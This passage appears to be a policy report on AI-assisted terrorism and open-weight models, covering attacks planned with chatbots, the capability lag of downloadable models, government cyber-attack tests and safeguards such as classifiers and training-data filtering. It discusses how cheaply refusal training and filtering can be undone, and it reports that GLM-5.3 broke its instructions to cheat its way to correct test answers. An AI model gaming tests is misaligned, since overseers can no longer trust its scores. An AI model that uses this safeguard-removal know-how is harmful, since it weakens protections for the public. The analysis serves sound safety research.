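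The Palm Springs bombing is harder to judge. In May 2025 Guy Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in California, killing himself and injuring four people. The FBI said that he had researched explosives with an AI chat program but did not name it, so whether the model was open or closed is unknown. According to Black Eagle, Bartkus had no training and got basic technical knowledge from AI, including which chemicals to use. The brief puts Michael Gann, whom prosecutors charged that year with taking home-made bombs to Manhattan, in the same group. In all three cases, according to the brief, AI served only as a research aid, and people had to get the materials and build the devices. Prosecutors accused a friend of Bartkus of sending him a large amount of the main chemical. People have built such bombs without AI for decades. Whether Bartkus would have is uncertain, but of the attackers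 so far, he is the one for whom AI's help most likely mattered.

In other cases AI had little to do with the violence. A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written his manifesto with ChatGPT's help, according to the German broadcaster DW, but he didn't need a manifesto to carry out the attack. Some lists of such cases include the man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on the same day as the Las Vegas explosion, because he prepared with Meta's AI-enabled smart glasses, as the advocacy site United with Israel reported. He used the glasses to film the streets, which he could have done with any small camera, and he attacked with a truck and guns.

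AI's role in the most recent plots is less clear. In August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he may have used AI in the planning, but have not disclosed the model or what it supplied. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, 2026) describes the arrest. Its publisher, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. At the 2024 rate, the EU alone would have had about 100 terrorist attacks in that time, so known AI use is still confined to a minority of cases.

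The number of terrorist plots that use AI is rising. Broekaert and Webber (2025) keep a database of these plots and report in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* that attackers use AI to learn about explosives and avoiding detection, to make pictures of the planned attack, and to refine their tactics in conversation with chatbots. But the number would rise even if AI didn't help attackers, because they are adopting chatbots along with everyone else. Black Eagle concedes that measuring AI's effect would require a baseline from before 2022, which it lacks.

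Conversation with a chatbot may matter more than the information it provides. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers used to get support from "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted them on social media and urged them on. Some now turn to ChatGPT, though he doesn't think it has replaced human planners. If a chatbot can keep a person going through setbacks, it supplies some of the persistence that Amodei's objection assumes most disturbed people lack. None of the cases above shows this happening over months of work.

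The strongest evidence that AI helps comes from an organisation. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years ago. *The Handler Was the App*, by Ingram, retells one of their stories. Fighters on motorcycles kept dying in the trenches around army bases, so a commander who had seen a motorcycle jump a bridge in a film asked a chatbot how to clear them. It gave him steps, mechanics tuned the engines, and the riders practised over trenches filled with broken glass and fire until they stopped falling in, after which they took a base. The group might have managed this without AI, since the idea came from a film and most of the effort went into practice. But it could act on the advice because it had mechanics, riders and time, which a loner usually lacks.

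In the attacks by individuals where the model is known, it is a closed one. Extremists share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to researchers who spoke to DW. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests in which investigators for the US Congress got viable attack plans from common platforms, which Juelich names as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. For conventional attacks, then, open weights currently add little to what closed services already provide, so extremists have had little reason to use open models. That could change if the closed services became stricter. The known cases may also understate the use of open models, because a model on someone's own computer leaves no records with a provider for the police to request.

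### The Belfer Center's predictions

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out the causes in advance. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Juelich and others published in October 2026, does this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, sketches two hypothetical attacks, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

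In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. He takes these thresholds from laws on frontier AI. He expects the harm to come through biology, chemistry or computers, and the attacker to have used either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

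The prediction that an attack would involve either an open-weight model or a poorly guarded closed one is harder to refute than it sounds. Only an attack with a well-guarded closed model would refute it, and after a disaster few people would describe the safeguards as good. Grading each closed model's safeguards beforehand would make the test stricter. Predicting that the model would be open-weight would be stricter still, and would bear directly on whether publishing weights is the main danger.

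The expectation about methods is easier to get wrong, and the record so far counts against it, since the attackers described above used bombs, knives, vehicles and guns. Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should treat conventional threats as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The New Orleans truck attack left 14 dead and dozens wounded, which is fairly close to Casper's threshold. A slightly worse attack of that kind, planned with a chatbot, could become the first major AI-enabled terrorist event even if it involved none of the weapons the pre-mortem covers.

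## How quickly frontier capability reaches downloadable models and home computers

The individual attackers whose AI model is known used closed ones, but open-weight models with similar abilities tend to follow within months.

Researchers measure this lag by giving open-weight and closed models the same tests and finding the date on which a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so it is shortest when measured on release day. Nobody had done so by 3 December, when the lag reached 93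 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date.

The estimated lag can also change by months depending on which frontier model a downloadable model is compared with. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on an index from the research group Epoch AI. That is above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is eight months if measured from GPT-5's release and five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro's.

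### General capability

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single number. In October 2025, Epoch found that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months). The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in summer 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

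In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the lag again with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This standard is generous to open-weight models, because Epoch recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

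The gap in points suggests a similar lag. Open-weight models averaged 8 points below the frontier, which according to Epoch AI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points correspond to about seven months. On this index, six or seven months is a better estimate than four of how long an open-weight model takes to really equal a given closed one. Raschka's rule is also strict, but it gives only three months for the best open-weight model in December. Either the lag has shortened since May or the two indexes weight different skills.

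It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch's second figure, four months, is slightly longer than its first but well inside the earlier confidence interval. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla also estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months.

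Extrapolations like this deserve little trust. In June 2026, Dborin (*Prediction*, 2026) half-jokingly extended the shrinking lag on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December that year. The same analysis on 18 separate benchmarks showed that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka used a related index from the same company and found the best open-weight model three months behind.

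Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to make models more useful, then the others work out how it was done and catch up. They find that open-weight models take about half as long in each era as in the one before to match the era's first leading closed model. In the era of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, it took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and six to pass GPT-5.2. The six-month figure is only about 30% shorter than 8.5 months, not half. Matching the first model of an era also doesn't mean matching the frontier, which has moved on by then.

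### The AI Security Institute's tests of computer attacks

Most people would worry more about an open-weight model's particular dangerous skills than its general score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' ability to attack computers since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June), with earlier closed models.

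AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, analysing programs without their source code, and cryptography. The tasks had four levels of difficulty: 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years' experience, 19 someone with three to ten years, and eight someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

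AISI also tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack alone. Its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and stopped at around step 11. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even at release.

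From the two sets of results, AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months. Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. This is better evidence of a shrinking lag than the general indexes provide, because AISI measured both periods with a consistent set of narrow tasks. But the newer result is based on only two models. AISI also warned that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the unusually large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

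The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in each comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. About 70 V4-Pro runs on the network cost as much as one Opus run, although extra runs don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same place. AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so its actual bills may have differed.

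AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the results probably understate what they can do slightly. But the simulated network had no defenders watching it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on the narrow tasks because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

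### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot announced a stronger model, Kimi K3, the same month. AISI tested it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each run has an independent 10% chance of success, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success. But a rate based on a single success is very uncertain, and on a real network the failed runs might alert somebody.

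Kimi K3 did much worse at a harder skill, writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to take control of a target. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and awards credit for each stage completed toward a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers had turned off those models' safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' capability rather than what the public could get from them.

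The shortfall didn't last long. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete exploits without human help. They describe Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits, and Anthropic had announced that model about five months before their analysis. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains if people regard open ones as dangerous. Epoch AI, which had no such interest, also used GLM-5.3 to produce working exploits for the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*).

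In October 2026 Epoch estimated that downloadable models lag the frontier in cyber capability by six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind this estimate in *The Epoch Brief*, but advise caution because some of them come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, above GPT-5.4 (157, March) but below GPT-5.5 (162, April) and Mythos Preview (165, April). The frontier had reached 171 by then. Lyptus Research found a similar lag of about 5.7 months in a study of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder.

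Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in computer attacks than in general ability, but CAISI (2026) found the opposite for GLM-5.2. It matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability, and Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in cyber ability. Which lag is longer probably depends on the model and the tests. Developers can also train a model for one skill, so the lag in any particular dangerous skill may have no fixed relationship to the general lag.

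### What a home computer can run

These figures are for the best open-weight model of any size, not for models that run at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how far the frontier was ahead of models that fit on one top gaming card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The average lag was 6.3 months on a general index, 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

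A simple calculation shows what fits. People who run models at home usually compress each weight to about half a byte, at some cost in quality. At that size a model with 40 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes and fits on a card with 32. TechInformed gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights:

2,800,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes, or 1.4 terabytes

1,400 ÷ 32 = 43.75, so 44 cards

At $2,500 each, the cards alone would cost $110,000.

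The card also needs room for the text the model is working on. Epoch allowed about 6.6 gigabytes for this, enough for roughly 8,000 tokens, and another 2 gigabytes for the software, which limited the model to about 40 billion weights. But reasoning models could already write an average of 20,000 tokens to answer a question, which takes about 15 gigabytes and lowers the limit to about 25 billion weights by Epoch's formula. Long tasks, such as planning an attack on a network, therefore leave less room for the model. A user can move part of a larger model into the computer's ordinary memory, but it then runs much more slowly.

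Newer evidence on home hardware is less direct. Mozilla's September 2026 comparison gives the gap for single-GPU models in points, which don't convert easily into months. If Epoch's range of six to twelve months still held, a model running on a gaming card in December 2026 would match the frontier of between December 2025 and June 2026. The later part of that range includes Mythos Preview. A model on one gaming card seems very unlikely to match it at building exploits, since Kimi K3, which is 70 times the size that fits on the card, completed none on ExploitBench in July. Epoch's lag is based on science questions and user votes, so it is probably a poor guide to exploit building.

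### Renting instead of owning

Somebody who can't afford 44 gaming cards can rent data-centre GPUs instead. GLM-5.3 needs sixteen of them, which would cost half a million dollars to buy. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU per hour, they would cost $48 an hour, or a little over $1,100 for a day. Using a hosting company's copy of the model is cheaper still, because many customers share the same machines. AISI's estimate of $46 for a full run with GLM-5.2 is based on this kind of shared hosting.

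So money is a weak barrier to using the largest models if the attacker is willing to deal with a company that could notice the misuse. A company that rents out bare machines is less likely to notice than one that hosts the model, because it does not normally see what the customer asks the model. An attacker who wants no company involved must either pay a lot or use a smaller and older kind of model. That choice will get easier if small models keep improving. In Epoch's 2025 data, models that fit on a gaming graphics card were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena, compared with 80 for frontier models.

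### Why capability spreads

This happens partly because developers learn to get more from the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Grok 4, a closed model xAI released about six months earlier, scored slightly lower and took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as many. Epoch marks the Grok 4 figure as speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Moonshot needed far less computing power for a similar result. Experience also helps. The Interconnects essay *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for how such a small model could rival the leading American ones is that Z.ai is very good at this work, having trained models of this line for longer than almost anyone in the industry.

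Developers trying to catch up also know what has already worked. According to Cloutier and colleagues, other developers identify the main advances behind a new frontier model and reproduce them. When OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it didn't publish the full method, but anyone could see that longer reasoning gave better answers. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 followed about four months later.

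Developers can also train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. They send a strong model many questions, save its answers and working, and train their own model to produce similar text. This costs much less than discovering good reasoning through trial and error. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, while a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs scored 62%. R1 was also an open-weight model, so no closed developer could have prevented this by blocking suspicious customers.

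Distillation may also explain why a model can be close to the frontier in some skills and far behind in others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. If closed models refuse to write exploits, their outputs contain few to learn from, and a model trained on those outputs will be weaker at writing them. The safeguards on closed models would then also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight models. But GLM-5.3's results only weeks later suggest that a determined developer can make up the difference in other ways.

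The same advances also improve small models, so people need less hardware. In June 2023 GPT-4, which Epoch lists at about 1.8 trillion weights, scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond. By May 2025 a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights scored 61%. The smaller model needs less than a hundredth of the memory and fits easily on a gaming card. The comparison exaggerates the progress because GPT-4 contained a great deal of knowledge that this test does not cover, but the change over two years would be striking even after a large correction.

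Falling prices spread access even when the models' capabilities stay the same. Almost anybody can afford a run on AISI's network, whether it costs $1.19 or $46. Prices can also rise, as DeepSeek's did, but even if V4-Pro's whole bill rose fivefold, a run would cost about $6.

Theft could remove the lag, because someone who copied the weights of an unreleased closed model would immediately have a frontier model. A government that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, which wouldn't help a lone attacker, but a thief who put them online would let anyone download them. Something similar happened with a much weaker model in March 2023, when somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA about a week after Meta started giving them to approved researchers.

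### Tuned benchmarks and unreleased models

Epoch thinks its estimates may understate the true gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. Cloutier and colleagues describe how a developer can do this by building practice tasks that closely resemble the public test and training the model on them. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly, they say, because Anthropic's software around the model is better.

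Cheating can also raise scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with several stages, but that in separate tests the model broke its instructions to reach correct answers. When a model cheats, a high score can reflect a loophole in the test instead of the skill the test was supposed to measure, and that loophole wouldn't help a criminal attack a real target.

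Tests based on real work are harder to prepare for. Epoch gave six leading models eleven tasks from its own staff's work, with the context a new employee would get. According to Mantell and Stewart, no model could reliably do the work to Epoch's standard. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. The gap looks larger than three or four months of progress would produce, although eleven tasks are too few to quantify it.

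The other reason for understatement is that developers have models they haven't released. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also estimate that Fable 5 came out 114 days after Mythos finished training, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Ergo's weights came out 175 days after Fable 5 had reached the same score. Adding the 114 and 175 days gives 289 days, or more than nine months, from a finished closed model to an open-weight one of equal general ability.

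The right starting date depends on the question. Counting from the end of training shows how quickly open-weight developers catch up with the industry's best work. Defenders who get early access to a closed model can also use the extra months to prepare. But only the release date of an open-weight model matters to someone waiting to misuse it, and a longer estimate of the lag doesn't change that date.

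### A short lag and a dangerous threshold

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a comparison of their capabilities, so it can't show whether either is dangerous. If no model could help anybody make a weapon, an open-weight model one day behind the frontier would add nothing to the risk. If closed models had become able to help three years ago, open-weight models with a two-year lag would have been able to help for the past year.

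The models of summer 2026 show how poorly a model's index score can reflect its ability to build exploits. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out, but it had completed none of the 41 exploits. GLM-5.3 was still five points short of Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index in October. Yet only a specific test could reveal that it could already build complete exploits, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

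Results for one kind of harm also can't be assumed to hold for another. AISI tested only computer attacks and says its results support no inference about other abilities. Each of the 41 exploits either worked or failed on a computer, where a model can check its own attempts and try again for a few dollars. An open-weight model that matches frontier models on written biology questions has not passed a comparable test, because its user would still have to make the organism in a laboratory.

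## What can still be controlled before and after weights are published

The developer of a closed model has five main safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, screens conversations with classifiers, monitors accounts, bans users, and can change or withdraw the model at any time. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, so it is the only safeguard that comes with a download. Anyone who has the weights can remove it cheaply without making the model much less capable.

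A classifier is a separate program that reads a conversation and stops it if it looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version added 23% to the computation needed and refused 3,800 in every million ordinary exchanges. The newer system checks every exchange using very little computation and sends only the suspicious ones to a more computationally demanding classifier. It flags about 500 exchanges in a million and uses less than a fortieth of the computation of an intermediate version. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. These are Anthropic's own results, but they suggest that strong screening no longer has to add much computation or refuse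 many ordinary requests.

Amodei says classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money, because nothing obliges companies to keep them. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a classifier alongside it, which helps companies building legitimate products, but someone who wants help with a weapon will not run the classifier.

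A developer that serves its model itself can monitor an account over time, which can reveal a plan that isn't evident from any single request, and can then ban the user. Neither is possible when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers could do both, but the model's developer has little power to require it to.

Of all the safeguards, publishing weights most completely removes the developer's ability to withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that model is downloaded from Hugging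 Face more than three million times a month.

### A gap in Amodei's defences

Amodei's first defence against AI-assisted biological weapons is for companies to put guardrails on their models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 reply to his essay, points out that he never mentions open models in nearly 20,000 words. A company's refusals, classifiers and bans protect the public only from misuse of that company's model. If a downloadable model of similar ability follows within months, the disturbed loner in Amodei's scenario can wait for it. The reply assumes a lag of six to twelve months, which is longer than most of the 2026 estimates.

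The same reply quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. He expects that by the time open models become really dangerous, closed models will be so far ahead that governments using them would probably discover a terrorist group, and could limit the damage if they didn't. This would take something close to worldwide surveillance of people who run open models. According to the reply, it is doubtful that any country could set this up in time, or that people should want it. The reply also notes that AI can already help with some biological work, while the superintelligent systems needed for protection don't exist yet. Kokotajlo's answer therefore gives little reassurance about the next year or two.

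As well as guardrails on models, Amodei wants companies that make DNA to order to screen what they sell, and he wants research into early detection, air purification and faster vaccines. These measures would work whichever model an attacker had used, so the reply goes too far in suggesting that open models undermine most or all of his defences. But he doesn't expect much from defences against an outbreak, because a pathogen spreads on its own while vaccines have to be delivered to people. He calls preventive safeguards the main line of defence for now, and guardrails on closed models are a large part of those.

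### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the underlying knowledge remains in the model. The main attempt at a lasting safeguard is to stop the model from learning that knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the data. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a classifier to put harmless documents back in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

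The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects close to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

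O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. This took up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as defeating the best safeguards that developers add after training. Harmless further training on Wikipedia articles, of the kind an ordinary customer might do, quickly broke those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

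Ten thousand training steps is still not many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing for someone who already has the data and the skill. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests, a fairly harmless substitute for the material an attacker would want, cost more than $200,000 to make.

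A filtered model can also use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well, so a search tool could provide much of the knowledge a model lacks. They argue that a person with the same search tool could find the paper too, which limits what the AI adds. This argument is weaker for a beginner who can find a paper but not understand it. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, stopped the models from using the supplied text until the researchers also retrained them.

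Filtering training data seems to work better for removing precise facts than for preventing behaviour. Models that other teams had trained on data with toxic text removed could still produce toxic text. Filtering may also be poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and a model trained without material on software flaws would be worse at programming. So filtering, the most promising safeguard for open weights, may help least with hacking, where open-weight models have already shown dangerous skill.

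Follow-up work in 2026 found larger effects at the training stage, but they were not very durable. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold cut in computing power. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger. But larger models needed proportionally less retraining to recover the knowledge.

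Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict how proteins behave, and developers usually publish the weights. Removing viral proteins from the data made the models worse at predictions about viruses but barely affected their other predictions. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for no more than about $80, even for the largest model. Missing data is a weaker obstacle for these models than for text models, because biologists share sequences openly.

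*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports short experiments on the *Deep Ignorance* models and concludes that filtering may add little or no real resistance to retraining. A month later, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reported a more hopeful result. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical knowledge and also actively suppressed it during training. Their model, with a billion weights, needed over 20 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one protected by filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 run, the cost would rise to about $1,000. That might deter an impulsive person, but it would hardly trouble a skilled group, which could then publish the restored model for everybody else.

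### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer who can't prevent tampering can at least find out before release what tampering would achieve, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could train the model to reach what the company calls High capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known threats. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

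Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They made a version that refused almost nothing, then trained it further to be as good as possible at biology, where it could use a web browser, and at computer attacks. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

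In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other three tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss.

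Extra training barely helped with computer attacks. OpenAI tested this with hacking puzzles and five simulated networks, four of them easy. No model completed any network without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Someone searching published code in private could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would be risky because defenders might notice. Most failures had little to do with hacking and happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon.

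The study also suggests that partial filtering may have little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model performed about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability. This conclusion and the model's small advantage over other open-weight models contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, that better software around the model might have improved its results, and that a determined attacker could have added back the biology data OpenAI had filtered out. They also acknowledge that most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, and that they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead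 because they didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way.

This was still a much better test than checking only whether the released model refuses harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems* identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. But the result applies only to one model at one time. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 succeeded on AISI's simulated network, so developers can no longer assume that open-weight models are very bad at such tasks.

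### The debate over marginal risk

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their framework has six steps: describe the threat, establish how large it is without open models, list existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the threat, ask how easily people could defend against the added threat, and state the assumptions. For instance, a model that writes convincing scam emails adds little risk if spam filters catch its emails as well as they catch those written by people. The reasoning is hard to fault for a single decision, because withholding a model that adds nothing to the danger gives up its benefits without protecting anyone.

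If every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up, so Wallace and colleagues themselves advise developers to consider absolute risk too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call OpenAI's comparison a moving target. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Each such release raises the baseline for the next developer, even a careful one, so the least cautious company sets the standard for the rest.

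Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would show how much risk has accumulated, but not what to do about it. If a developer finds that its model exceeds an agreed risk limit, but an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, withholding the new model achieves very little. A fixed limit works only if it stops the first release that would exceed it, which requires every developer capable of building such a model to accept the limit. Marginal-risk analysis, which counts only the risk a model adds to what is already available, is therefore a bad guide for governments deciding what all companies may do, even if it is reasonable for one company among many.

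Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as their baseline, treating it as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from a closed model. If classifiers work as well as Anthropic's tests suggest, attackers get much less than that from closed models on the most dangerous subjects. The marginal risk of publishing an equally capable model is then larger than the comparison implies, and it grows as closed services become stricter.

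### Ways to release a model

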